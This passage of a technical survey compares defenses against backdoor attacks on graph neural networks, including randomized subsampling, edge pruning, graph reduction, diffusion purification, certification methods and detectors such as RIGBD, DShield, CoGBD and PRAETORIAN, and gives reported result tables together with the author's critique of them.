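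However, a more general search can mistake ordinary sensitivity for a backdoor, which differs in that one rule works on many inputs. A search limited to one fixed pattern misses GTA, but a search that allows any change to any graph finds small triggers even in clean models. A defender needs a class of triggers broad enough to include the attacker's generator but narrow enough that a clean model has no equally small trigger. Such a class is harder to find for graphs because edges, features and placement can all vary at once.

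## Why does purifying or randomizing a graph give limited protection?

A defender who cannot reconstruct a trigger can still try to break it by altering every input before the model classifies it. This approach, called input purification, needs no information about the attack and can be very simple on images. For example, a blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. If a single white pixel (value 1) sits on a black background (value 0), averaging over three-by-three squares reduces it to 1/9, or about 0.11, while pixels well inside a large white object stay at 1. A defender can also cover part of the image or add noise to it, then restore it with a generative model that has learned what clean images look like. The model fills in what clean images usually contain, which is unlikely to include a trigger.

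Both methods work on images because small changes to a picture rarely change its label. A dog is still recognizable after a blur has slightly changed every pixel. In a graph, an edge is either present or absent, and removing one can greatly change what the graph represents. For example, ethanol without its hydrogen atoms is a chain of three nodes, C–C–O. Deleting the edge between carbon and oxygen leaves two different molecules, ethane and water, once hydrogen atoms fill the free bonds.

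Deleting an edge from a citation graph can change the prediction for a paper even though the paper's topic stays the same. Suppose a network averages each paper's value with its neighbors' values once, then predicts "databases" if the result is positive and "theory" if it is negative. A paper with a value of 0 cites two papers with values of 3 and −2, so its average is 0.33 and the prediction is "databases". If the defender deletes the edge to the paper with a value of 3, the average falls to −1 and the prediction becomes "theory".

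Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost when a defense deletes the wrong edges. They removed the densest subgraph they could find from each graph, in case it was the trigger. The attack success rate fell from 0.78 to 0.71 on Bitcoin and from 0.82 to 0.77 on Twitter, and it barely changed on COLLAB. Clean accuracy fell much more, by 0.11 to 0.17. On Bitcoin it was 0.53, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing between two classes of equal size.

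### Voting over random fragments

Zhang and colleagues' main defense, randomized subsampling, does not depend on finding the right edges. A graph with n nodes has s = n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes. The defender picks z of these pairs at random, keeps any edges among them and deletes all other edges. The defender repeats this to get many fragments of the same graph, 100 by default, then classifies each fragment and predicts the most common label.

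The vote comes with a guarantee, or certificate, that a small enough trigger cannot change the result. If a trigger changes R pairs, the probability that a fragment contains none of them is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

Such a fragment is identical with and without the trigger, so it gets the same label in both cases. The trigger can therefore change the label of at most a share 1 − q of the fragments. If the winning class has a share p of the votes without the trigger, it keeps at least p − (1 − q) with it. That is still a majority if

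$$q > 1.5 - p$$

For example, a class with 90% of the votes is safe if at least 60% of fragments are expected to miss the trigger. A trigger of T nodes changes at most T(T − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, and the certified trigger size is the largest T that meets the condition.

An average Twitter network has 63 nodes and 1,953 pairs of nodes, of which the default 13-node trigger can change up to 78. Even if every fragment of the clean graph gets the same label, q, the probability that a fragment contains none of those 78 pairs, must exceed 0.5. This limits the defender to 16 pairs per fragment, because q falls to 0.499 at 17. About half of all pairs in these networks are joined, so the classifier would have to recognize a fake account from roughly 8 of the network's 1,020 edges.

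By default, Zhang and colleagues keep 10% of the pairs, which makes the fragments more informative but the certificate much weaker. A four-node trigger changes up to six pairs, and a fragment misses all six with a probability of about 0.9⁶ = 0.53. For a five-node trigger, which changes up to ten pairs, the probability is about 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, which is too low to certify. The certified size therefore cannot exceed four nodes, however large the graph is. With 100 fragments it cannot exceed three, because even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 0.93, with 99.9% confidence.

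The same defense works on images if the defender keeps random pixels instead of random node pairs. Graphs are harder to protect because the number of node pairs a trigger can change grows roughly with the square of its size. A 13-pixel trigger changes 13 values, while a 13-node trigger can change 78 node pairs.

In practice, the defense can stop triggers well above the certified size. On Twitter, it cut the ASR by 0.39 for the 13-node trigger, while lowering clean accuracy by 0.02, but hardly reduced it for a 19-node one. This may be because the classifier trains on fragments of poisoned graphs and can learn to recognize what remains of a trigger. A fragment keeps more node pairs from the larger trigger (about 17 of 171) than from the smaller one (about 8 of 78). Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the small certified sizes, which is less likely because the 13-node trigger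 also far exceeds them.

Training on fragments is still necessary. When a classifier trained only on whole graphs was tested by voting over fragments, its clean accuracy was 0.48, no better than guessing, and its ASR was 0.97. Training on fragments raised clean accuracy to 0.71 and lowered the ASR to 0.35. That ASR is 0.47 below the undefended 0.82, but the paper's text reports a drop of 0.39. With either figure, much of the remaining ASR is ordinary error, since the same trigger had an ASR of 0.24 on a model without a backdoor.

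The certificate also treats the trained model as fixed, so poisoned training could already have made the model's predictions on clean graphs wrong. It covers only changes to edges, so it does not apply to feature triggers such as ABARC's, which survived a related form of smoothing.

### Deleting edges between dissimilar nodes

A defender can damage the graph less by deleting only suspicious edges. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes an early method based on the observations that ordinary poisoning attacks add edges more often than they remove edges or change features, and that they tend to connect dissimilar nodes. The method deletes edges between nodes with a low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features the two nodes share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If the nodes are papers and the features are words, two papers with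 four words each and two in common have a similarity of 2/6, or 0.33.

Dai and colleagues applied this idea to backdoors, using cosine similarity. Deleting the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity disconnects many triggers, but the poisoned nodes keep their false labels, so the network still trains on ordinary-looking nodes with the wrong class. A stricter version also discards the labels of all nodes at the ends of deleted edges, including some correct ones.

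On OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, pruning left GTA with an ASR of 1.4%, and also discarding labels lowered it to 0.04%. For random triggers with features copied from real nodes, pruning lowered the ASR from 61.0% to 8.9%, and also discarding labels lowered it to 3.2%. Most of the deleted edges belonged to the original graph. If the nodes set aside for testing were typical, the training graph had about 750,000 original edges, and the defender deleted over 75,000 edges to remove at most 9,600 that the attacker had added. On unpoisoned graphs, pruning lowered accuracy by about three points on Cora, Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but not on PubMed.

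Pruning relies on attackers adding edges and on those edges joining dissimilar nodes, and later attacks avoided one or the other. UGBA keeps trigger nodes similar to their neighbors, and its ASR on OGB-arxiv was still 93.1% with pruning and 91.0% with both pruning and label discarding. Pan and colleagues measured homophily on OGB-arxiv and found that UGBA's trigger nodes fit their surroundings almost as well as clean nodes did. A threshold high enough to catch most of UGBA's edges would therefore also delete a large share of the clean ones. SPEAR adds no edges for a defender to prune.

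### Merging nodes or thinning out edges

Engineers often shrink large graphs to save memory during training, and this also disturbs triggers. Coarsening merges groups of nearby nodes into single nodes, each with the group's combined features and most common label. Sparsification keeps the nodes but deletes some edges. *On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor* (Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods of each kind by reducing the training graph and then measuring the ASR on triggered test nodes.

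The table gives results, in percent, for their default methods with three-node triggers, averaged over three architectures. The last column is clean accuracy under UGBA's attack on OGB-arxiv.

| Training graph | GTA, PubMed | UGBA, PubMed | UGBA, OGB-arxiv | Accuracy, OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86.0 | 83.1 | 73.4 | 63.8 |
| Dissimilar edges pruned | 92.2 | 81.8 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
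| Coarsened to 70% of nodes | 48.2 | 66.4 | 50.0 | 61.7 |
| Coarsened to 30% of nodes | 44.4 | 56.8 | 28.4 | 60.5 |
| Sparsified to 70% of edges | 91.6 | 76.6 | 90.1 | 60.7 |
| Sparsified to 30% of edges | 97.7 | 57.9 | 48.4 | 54.5 |

Coarsening weakened both attacks but stopped neither. Sparsification sometimes strengthened them, and keeping 70% of the edges raised UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv by 17 points. If a paper keeps only 10 of its 14 neighbors, an attached trigger node contributes a twelfth instead of a sixteenth of a plain average over the paper, its neighbors and the trigger. The network therefore learns a stronger association from each poisoned node whose trigger survives.

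Zhu and colleagues attribute coarsening's success to the merging of trigger nodes, which keeps the network from being trained on the trigger's structure. On PubMed, coarsening the graph to 70% of its nodes merged 84% of UGBA's triggers but restored the original label of only 2.3% of the poisoned nodes. Merging cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same setting on OGB-arxiv merged only 2.5% of the triggers and the ASR still fell by 23 points.

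The protection also depends on the architecture. On OGB-arxiv, coarsening the graph to 70% of its nodes lowered UGBA's ASR from 96% to 55% for GraphSAGE and from 60% to 27% for a graph attention network, but only from 86% to 75% for a GCN. Coarsening made little difference against random triggers on PubMed, where none of the triggers merged even when the defender kept only 30% of the nodes.

Pruning raised GTA's ASR on PubMed here but lowered it from 86.6% to 28.1% in the experiments of Dai and colleagues. The poisoning budget may explain the conflict. Zhu and colleagues define it as 5% of all nodes, which is 986 on PubMed, while Dai and colleagues used 40. A three-node trigger can add four edges, so the attacker may have added about 3,900 edges to a training graph with some 28,000. A rule that deletes 10% of all edges could not remove them all. On OGB-arxiv, the same rule would delete more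 than twice as many edges as the attacker could have added, and pruning cut GTA's ASR to 0.2%.

Other figures in the study are harder to explain, such as the ASR of undefended GTA on OGB-arxiv, which is 37% in the coarsening results and 60% in the sparsification results. UGBA's undefended ASR is also more than 20 points below the figure from Dai and colleagues, even though the study's budget is about 50 times as large. The differences between rows of the table are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

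Graph reduction has nearly the opposite effect on ordinary attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks with Graph Reduction* (2024) found that sparsification removed many of the edges added by Mettack, a poisoning attack that aims to lower accuracy across the whole graph, while coarsening tended to amplify attacks. Removing each added edge undoes a little of Mettack's damage, but a backdoor attacker needs only enough intact triggers for the network to learn the association. Choosing a reduction method to resist one kind of attack may therefore make the other worse.

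### Rebuilding the graph with a diffusion model

Defenders can also use graph diffusion, which DMGNN uses to search for triggers, to reconstruct graphs much as image defenses use generative models to reconstruct images. The defender adds noise to the graph, and the diffusion model removes it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (2025) combines this denoising with one component that keeps the result faithful to the original graph and another that uses node features to remove remaining impurities. It is designed to counter both attacks on particular nodes and attacks on overall accuracy.

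*Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (2025) presents DiffSP, which adjusts how long it purifies each edge. DiffSP scores each node by how suspicious its surroundings are, then multiplies the scores of the two nodes an edge connects. For example, node scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a product of 0.72, while scores of 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.02. A higher product means longer purification, so edges between ordinary nodes change less.

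Both methods address ordinary adversarial attacks, and backdoors create extra problems for them. DiffSP returns a new adjacency matrix with the original feature matrix, so a feature trigger passes through unchanged. Triggers that resemble their surroundings, such as UGBA's, may also get low suspicion scores. The purifier also needs clean graphs to learn from. If the defender has only the poisoned data, the purifier may learn that triggers are a normal part of the graph and reproduce them. DMGNN avoids part of this problem because it does not rely only on what looks typical.

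A purifier downloaded ready-made could itself contain a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) presents an attack on graph diffusion models, so a defender who downloads one to purify graphs would have to check it for a backdoor too.

### What newer certificates guarantee

Randomized subsampling certifies predictions against changes to a test graph, while several newer methods certify against changes to the training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents PGNNCert, which divides the edges of the training data into groups, trains a separate classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. In the simpler version, each edge belongs to exactly one group, so a changed edge can affect only one classifier. If 38 of 50 classifiers vote for one class and 12 for another, changing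 12 edges can at most narrow the vote to 26 to 24. With 50 classifiers, the guarantee cannot cover more than 25 changes.

A second version puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same group. An attacker who adds a node then affects only one classifier, however many edges the new node has. This works better against backdoors, because a trigger usually consists of new nodes.

Certified accuracy, the measure of success, is the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under any attack within the limit. For the edge version on PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, it was 74.4% with no changes, 51.8% with five changed edges, 26.0% with ten and 0% with fifteen. An attacker who poisons 5% of the roughly 560 training graphs alters 28 of them, so changing even one edge in each would exceed the fifteen changes at which certified accuracy was 0%.

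Certificates for node classification are also limited because graphs have few labels and edges to divide into groups (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*). More groups allow a stronger guarantee but leave less data for each classifier. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, splitting the labels into 80 groups left each classifier about ten labels for seven classes, and the accuracy of the vote fell to about 40%, from 78.8% for a single GCN. Splitting the edges into more than 50 groups left the nodes almost unconnected.

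A classifier that ignores edges is immune to edge changes, so any certificate against those changes should at least match its accuracy. A voting scheme with lower certified accuracy offers no advantage over discarding the edges. A plain MLP, which ignores edges, reached 74.0% on Cora-ML and 70.4% on CiteSeer, where the GCN reached 67.5%. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that PGNNCert's certified accuracy against edge changes in node classification is below an MLP's accuracy.

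ST-GPA fills in the missing data after the split. To add labels, it spreads the known ones to neighboring nodes, trains a GNN on the result and keeps the most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, it connects nodes that a first GNN confidently assigns to the same class. Each group uses only its own data, so one changed label or edge still affects only one vote. Accuracy recovered to between 70% and 80% in most tests. The method could then use 80 groups for labels and 800 for edges, so in theory it could withstand at most 40 changed labels or 400 changed edges.

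UGBA's attack on Cora, with ten false labels and at most 40 new edges, would stay within each of these limits separately, but it makes both kinds of change at once. When ST-GPA divides both labels and edges, small graphs can be split into only about ten groups, and Gosch, Chen and colleagues report hardly any certified accuracy against even one change. The certificate also assumes that node features are trustworthy and that the attacker adds no nodes, which excludes both SPEAR and UGBA. On OGB-arxiv, the label certificate works but the edge certificate takes too much computation. The method for filling in data also relies on homophily.

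Feature triggers need a different approach. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gives the first certificates for GNNs whose training features an attacker has changed, including by a backdoor. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train, to replace the training process with equations. An optimization solver then searches for the worst possible feature changes. The guarantee holds only for infinitely wide networks, so it does not transfer directly to deployed GNNs.

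A complete certificate must also cover training and test changes together, because a training certificate doesn't cover triggers in test inputs and a test certificate treats the trained model as fixed. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the two. Differential privacy limits how much any small change in the data can affect a randomized procedure's output. The paper calculates this limit separately for randomized training and for random noise added to test inputs, then combines the results into one guarantee. The experiments use images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Applying the method to graph backdoors would require bounds for added nodes, changed edges and changed features, and the model would have to stay accurate enough under randomization for the guarantee to be useful.

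## Which defenses stop subgraph and feature triggers in node classification?

The defenses that do best in node-classification experiments have no robustness certificates. In most of them, the defender first searches the poisoned training graph for suspicious nodes, then trains a new network in a way that limits what it learns from them. The defenses differ mainly in what they treat as suspicious, and this largely determines which triggers they miss.

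### Unusual nodes, dissimilar neighbors and fast learning

Outlier detection relies on trigger nodes looking different from real ones. The usual detector, DOMINANT, is an autoencoder that reconstructs the feature and adjacency matrices. The defender then cuts the edges of the nodes with the largest reconstruction errors. Reconstructing the adjacency matrix requires scoring every pair of nodes, about 29 billion entries on OGB-arxiv.

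GNNGuard and RobustGCN change the network instead of the data. GNNGuard compares each node with its neighbors during message passing, gives similar neighbors more weight and cuts off the least similar ones. RobustGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of a single vector, and gives less weight to neighbors with wide distributions. Both were designed for ordinary adversarial attacks. In a backdoor attack, the network also trains on the trigger, and a trigger that always comes with the same label reliably predicts that label in the training data, so RobustGCN may not represent it as uncertain.

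Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), which comes from image classification, assumes that a network learns a trigger faster than the ordinary classes. The defender sets aside the examples that the network fits earliest, then trains the network to break the link between them and their label. Yu and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds for graphs, because a GNN can also classify many ordinary nodes from a small part of their neighborhood. In a citation graph, for example, a clean paper that cites only its own field is probably easy to learn too.

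### Predictions that swing when edges disappear

*Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces RIGBD, a defense from the team that built DPGBA. RIGBD relies on the fact that a subgraph trigger acts through an edge. Removing that edge should shift a poisoned node's prediction away from the target class, whereas a clean node's prediction seldom depends on one edge.

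The obvious test is to delete one edge at a time, but a trigger attached by two edges survives the loss of either. RIGBD deletes every edge with probability β, predicts all the labels again, and repeats this K times. A node's score is

$$s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}\left(p_i, p_i^k\right)$$

where $p_i$ holds the predicted class probabilities on the full graph and $p_i^k$ those after the k-th round of deletions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. With two classes, a swing from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.2, 0.8) adds 1.34 to the score, and a drift from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15) adds 0.01.

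With the default values of β = 0.5 and K = 20, a trigger attached by one edge is cut off in about ten of the 20 rounds, and one attached by two edges in about five. On OGB-arxiv, ten rounds of random edge dropping took 0.09 seconds, while deleting edges one by one took 42.56 seconds.

This works only if clean nodes keep low scores, so the detection network ignores each node's own features and averages only its neighbors' features. Suppose a node with the value 0 has four neighbors with the value 5. An average that includes the node is 4, and it falls to 3.33 if two neighbors are removed. The average of the neighbors alone is 5 in both cases.

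Real neighbors differ, so the average still varies. Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that it strays by t or more from its expected value:

$$P\left(\lVert h_i^k - \mathbb{E}[h_i] \rVert_2 \geq t\right) \leq 2M \exp\left(-\frac{d_k t^2}{2\rho^2 B^2 M}\right)$$

M is the number of features, B the largest feature value, $d_k$ the number of neighbors left, and ρ the most by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The bound is tighter for nodes with many neighbors, but it is very loose. For an OGB-arxiv paper that keeps 7 of its 14 neighbors, the right-hand side stays above 1 until t reaches about 14ρB, even though the layer's averages can't be longer than 11.3ρB.

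The measurements are more convincing than the theorem. On Cora, nodes poisoned by UGBA had an average score of 12.7, while clean nodes with one to three neighbors averaged at most 0.66. The gap was narrower on Texas, a small graph in which connected nodes tend to differ, where the corresponding figures were 4.1 and 1.48.

RIGBD selects suspects from the scores by taking the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class, then going down the ranking until two nodes in a row have other labels. This needs no preset cutoff, but a clean node at the top would give the wrong target class.

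In the RIGBD paper's own tests on six datasets, RIGBD kept ASR at or below 0.34% against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. The paper excludes feature triggers on the grounds that an attacker can create fake accounts more easily than edit someone else's attributes. A feature trigger has no edge for RIGBD to delete, and the detection network leaves out the node's own features, which contain the trigger.

### Labels that conflict with the rest of the node

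DShield looks for nodes whose labels conflict with everything else about them. In a dirty-label attack, a poisoned node has the target class's label but much of the content of its true class. A network trained on the labels places this node near genuine target-class nodes, while a self-supervised network, which trains without labels, places it far from them.

Yu and colleagues train both kinds. The self-supervised network works on two altered copies of the graph, each with some edges and feature values missing. Training brings a node's two vectors together, pushes the vectors of different nodes apart, and requires that the original features can be reconstructed from the vectors. For each class, the defender then measures the distance between every two labeled nodes in both networks and keeps the increase:

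$$D_s = \max\left(D_{ssl} - D_{sl},\; 0\right)$$

$D_{ssl}$ holds the distances between nodes in the self-supervised network, which is trained without labels, and $D_{sl}$ holds those in the ordinary network, which is trained with them. If a poisoned node and a genuine target-class node are 9 apart without labels and 2 apart with them, their entry is the difference, 7. Two genuine nodes that are 3 apart without labels and 2 apart with them get an entry of 1.

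Clean-label attacks create no such conflict because their labels are correct. For these, DShield uses the backdoored network's heavy reliance on the altered features. It calculates which features support each node's label, sets the others to zero, reduces the result to a few dimensions with UMAP, and measures distances between nodes again.

A clustering algorithm takes a weighted sum of the two distance tables and looks for one main group containing more than half of the class's labeled nodes, with the remaining nodes treated as suspects. DShield then scores each class by how far its suspects lie from its main group, and treats only the classes with outlying scores as target classes. Suspects in the other classes return to the training set. The method therefore assumes that poisoned nodes do not outnumber genuine ones in the target class.

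The evaluation covers 21 attacks: ten dirty-label and two clean-label attacks on nodes, five adaptive attacks, and four attacks on graph classification. The table gives the ASR in percent for seven of them against a GCN, without a defense and then with DShield.

| Attack | Trigger | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Subgraph | 53.1 → 1.3 | 62.8 → 35.9 | 98.9 → 0 | 84.8 → 0 |
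| GTA | Subgraph | 96.2 → 0.7 | 96.5 → 0.7 | 95.2 → 0.5 | 52.1 → 0.9 |
| UGBA | Subgraph | 97.5 → 1.3 | 93.3 → 2.2 | 94.8 → 3.5 | 99.4 → 0 |
| GB-FGSM | One attached node | 97.3 → 2.5 | 99.7 → 0.7 | 100 → 0 | 82.9 → 35.7 |
| EBA | Features, labels changed | 71.8 → 3.0 | 84.8 → 2.8 | 56.9 → 0 | 81.2 → 0 |
| GCBA | Features, labels kept | 81.7 → 1.1 | 78.9 → 1.9 | 60.5 → 1.7 | 26.8 → 0 |
| PerCBA | Features, labels kept | 84.9 → 3.4 | 100 → 8.1 | 7.1 → 0 | 18.1 → 0 |

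On PubMed, the 35.9% left for SBA is close to what an unpoisoned network gives. GB-FGSM on OGB-arxiv looks like a real exception. The attacker optimizes its trigger to fool networks in general, so the trigger may work partly without poisoning.

Yu and colleagues compared DShield with six other defenses: pruning, pruning with label removal, smoothing, ABL, and two versions of XGBD, which flags a node if a small explanatory subgraph is enough to predict its label. On OGB-arxiv, none of the six reduced the success rate of the UGBA attack below 98%. On Cora, the GTA attack had a success rate of 97.8% against ABL, slightly higher than the 96.2% it had with no defense.

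The two halves of DShield stop different attacks. On Cora, removing the reconstruction part of the self-supervised training raised UGBA's ASR to 63.8%, while GCBA's stayed below 1%. Removing UMAP raised GCBA's ASR to 74.5%, while UGBA's stayed near 0%.

The graph-classification test used versions of SBA, EBA and GCBA, plus a fourth attack based on subgraphs. It covered two protein datasets and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of the graphs poisoned. These three bring the total to seven datasets. Yu and colleagues report that both warning signs also appear in graph classification, and that DShield needs only slight changes to use them.

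### Nodes that fit their neighborhood badly

CoGBD, the defense based on feature-based homophily, trains an autoencoder with three error terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert M - \hat{M} \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert X - \hat{M} \rVert^2$$

X holds the node features, M holds the combined features of each node's neighbors, and hats mark reconstructions. The third term compares a node with the reconstruction of its neighborhood, so it is large for a node that differs from its neighbors. The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest total error. It treats flagged nodes without labels as trigger nodes and removes their edges, and it treats flagged nodes with labels as poisoned.

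Many flagged nodes are clean, so the second stage weights each node by how suspicious it is:

$$s_i = \sigma\left(-\frac{e_i - \mu_e}{\tau \sigma_e}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the node's error, $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of all errors, τ sets how sharply the score changes, and σ without a subscript is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The minus sign must be a misprint. With τ at 0.5, a node one standard deviation above the mean would get a score of 0.12, but according to the text, it should be high. Without the minus sign, the score would be 0.88.

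Pan and colleagues tested CoGBD and seven other defenses against four attacks. They poisoned 40 nodes on Cora, 160 on PubMed and Flickr, and 565 on OGB-arxiv. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, in percent, averaged over five runs. The "None" rows are for an undefended GCN.

| Attack | Defense | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | None | 99.8 / 82.7 | 97.4 / 84.6 | 100 / 45.4 | 92.7 / 65.1 |
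| GTA | GNNGuard | 39.0 / 77.3 | 27.2 / 79.6 | 3.6 / 45.0 | 1.1 / 65.0 |
| GTA | RobustGCN | 100 / 82.5 | 100 / 85.5 | 99.8 / 41.0 | 86.9 / 61.0 |
| GTA | Smoothing | 53.0 / 75.6 | 52.6 / 84.5 | 40.8 / 41.6 | 38.7 / 61.6 |
| GTA | ABL | 31.4 / 81.2 | 50.7 / 84.5 | 0 / 41.2 | 45.2 / 64.1 |
| GTA | Pruning | 20.6 / 82.5 | 21.9 / 84.9 | 0 / 42.0 | 0.1 / 66.0 |
| GTA | Outlier detection | 59.6 / 82.8 | 40.0 / 85.3 | 0 / 42.6 | 0 / 66.9 |
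| GTA | RIGBD | 9.7 / 84.7 | 2.3 / 84.6 | 0 / 44.5 | 0 / 62.7 |
| GTA | CoGBD | 0 / 83.5 | 0.9 / 85.2 | 0 / 45.4 | 0 / 65.1 |
| UGBA | None | 99.6 / 82.2 | 99.5 / 85.1 | 98.8 / 43.6 | 99.1 / 65.5 |
| UGBA | GNNGuard | 28.4 / 77.4 | 20.0 / 80.0 | 0 / 43.9 | 78.7 / 66.4 |
| UGBA | RobustGCN | 88.2 / 82.4 | 94.1 / 85.5 | 92.3 / 40.7 | 94.9 / 61.2 |
| UGBA | Smoothing | 49.3 / 77.0 | 50.6 / 84.4 | 27.4 / 41.3 | 27.1 / 60.6 |
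| UGBA | ABL | 55.1 / 83.1 | 28.8 / 84.7 | 0 / 40.9 | 79.1 / 64.2 |
| UGBA | Pruning | 97.3 / 82.0 | 100 / 85.2 | 99.0 / 41.8 | 92.7 / 63.8 |
| UGBA | Outlier detection | 0 / 83.3 | 23.5 / 84.9 | 0 / 41.2 | 0 / 65.0 |
| UGBA | RIGBD | 13.2 / 84.0 | 11.8 / 84.5 | 0 / 44.9 | 0 / 66.3 |
| UGBA | CoGBD | 0 / 84.3 | 1.1 / 84.3 | 0 / 44.4 | 2.9 / 65.4 |
| DPGBA | None | 96.6 / 82.4 | 99.0 / 83.6 | 100 / 44.1 | 96.8 / 65.1 |
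| DPGBA | GNNGuard | 89.4 / 78.1 | 96.1 / 81.7 | 92.9 / 44.6 | 96.8 / 65.1 |
| DPGBA | RobustGCN | 97.6 / 80.2 | 97.6 / 85.0 | 100 / 41.4 | 96.6 / 65.1 |
| DPGBA | Smoothing | 51.7 / 74.9 | 64.6 / 83.0 | 97.3 / 42.1 | 47.0 / 60.1 |
| DPGBA | ABL | 96.9 / 79.9 | 99.7 / 82.3 | 94.8 / 41.2 | 50.7 / 63.2 |
| DPGBA | Pruning | 20.8 / 80.4 | 40.7 / 84.4 | 91.7 / 43.8 | 0.2 / 63.5 |
| DPGBA | Outlier detection | 94.1 / 81.8 | 99.6 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 44.5 | 96.9 / 64.7 |
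| DPGBA | RIGBD | 12.4 / 83.0 | 1.6 / 83.7 | 9.8 / 43.2 | 0 / 65.0 |
| DPGBA | CoGBD | 0 / 84.7 | 0 / 85.5 | 0 / 43.2 | 0.1 / 66.0 |
| SPEAR | None | 97.3 / 84.1 | 92.8 / 84.9 | 100 / 44.3 | 96.6 / 66.9 |
| SPEAR | GNNGuard | 52.6 / 79.6 | 70.1 / 81.5 | 44.9 / 44.3 | 97.5 / 67.8 |
| SPEAR | RobustGCN | 90.8 / 81.4 | 91.5 / 85.5 | 100 / 40.8 | 96.0 / 61.4 |
| SPEAR | Smoothing | 85.6 / 76.2 | 87.1 / 84.7 | 96.8 / 41.2 | 83.3 / 61.2 |
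| SPEAR | ABL | 97.1 / 83.9 | 93.1 / 84.6 | 20.0 / 40.9 | 95.1 / 64.4 |
| SPEAR | Pruning | 99.6 / 81.9 | 95.4 / 85.0 | 95.9 / 42.0 | 98.9 / 65.7 |
| SPEAR | Outlier detection | 99.4 / 83.6 | 90.0 / 85.4 | 90.4 / 40.7 | 72.6 / 66.2 |
| SPEAR | RIGBD | 62.3 / 83.9 | 90.0 / 85.4 | 100 / 43.5 | 96.6 / 66.6 |
| SPEAR | CoGBD | 0 / 83.4 | 7.3 / 84.8 | 0 / 43.6 | 0 / 67.2 |

Without a defense, subgraph and feature triggers both succeed on more than 90% of nodes. RIGBD keeps the success rate of every subgraph attack below 15%, but SPEAR, which uses feature triggers, still succeeds on 62% to 100% of nodes. CoGBD works against both types, limiting SPEAR to 0% to 7% and the subgraph attacks to less than 3%. RobustGCN gives almost no protection against any of the attacks, and GNNGuard works against GTA but not DPGBA.

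ABL does best on Flickr, where its clean accuracy is about 41%, which suggests that the network mostly predicts the largest class. SPEAR's attack success rate against ABL there is exactly 20.00%, which is what five runs would average if one reached 100% and the other four 0%.

SPEAR is the easiest of the four attacks for CoGBD's detector to catch. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's ASR stayed below 1% when any one of the three error terms was removed, but removing the third term raised UGBA's ASR to 54.2% and DPGBA's to 79.3%.

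Some of the reported detection rates can't be right as stated. On Cora, CoGBD reportedly finds 80% of UGBA's poisoned nodes and 71% of its trigger nodes, or about 117 nodes, but 3% of the graph is at most 85 nodes.

Pan and colleagues, who present CoGBD as the first defense that works on both subgraph and feature triggers, chose the attacks, budgets and rival defenses in this comparison. They did not include DShield, which had already stopped three feature-trigger attacks in 2025. Nobody appears to have tested DShield against SPEAR.

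### Predictable and influential trigger nodes

PRAETORIAN, the defense in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, uses reconstruction in nearly the opposite way. Yang and colleagues hide a node's features, have an autoencoder infer them from the surroundings, and treat a good reconstruction as suspicious. This internal-correlation score is

$$S_{int}(i) = \frac{1}{\left(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\right)^3}$$

where $x_i'$ is the reconstruction. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and 0.9 gives 1,000.

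The two ideas are compatible. If every trigger joins a node of type A to a node of type B, the nodes it joins can be very dissimilar, which CoGBD measures, and the autoencoder can still easily predict each from the other once it has learned the pattern.

The second score measures a node's external influence. The defender blanks out the node's features, reruns a trained classifier and records how much the neighbors' predicted probabilities change on average, using KL divergence plus a symmetric variant. PRAETORIAN adds the two scores with weights that depend on how many suspects it finds with each score alone. It then spreads the totals along edges, so that a trigger's high score reaches the labeled node it is attached to. Finally, it sets the cutoff at the largest gap near the top of the ranking.

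Yang and colleagues support this with a theorem. They split a trigger's total influence on a prediction into the separate effects of its nodes and the extra effect of their combination, and prove that at least one part is half the total or more. This is true of any two quantities that add up to a third. The theorem does not show that the scores measure those parts, and ease of reconstruction is an indirect sign of a combined effect.

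The experiments are better evidence for using both scores. On OGB-arxiv, GTA still had an attack success rate of 96.0% when the defense used internal correlation alone. With external influence alone, the rate was 99.1% for UGBA and 92.7% for DPGBA. Using both scores reduced the rate to below 0.1% for all three attacks.

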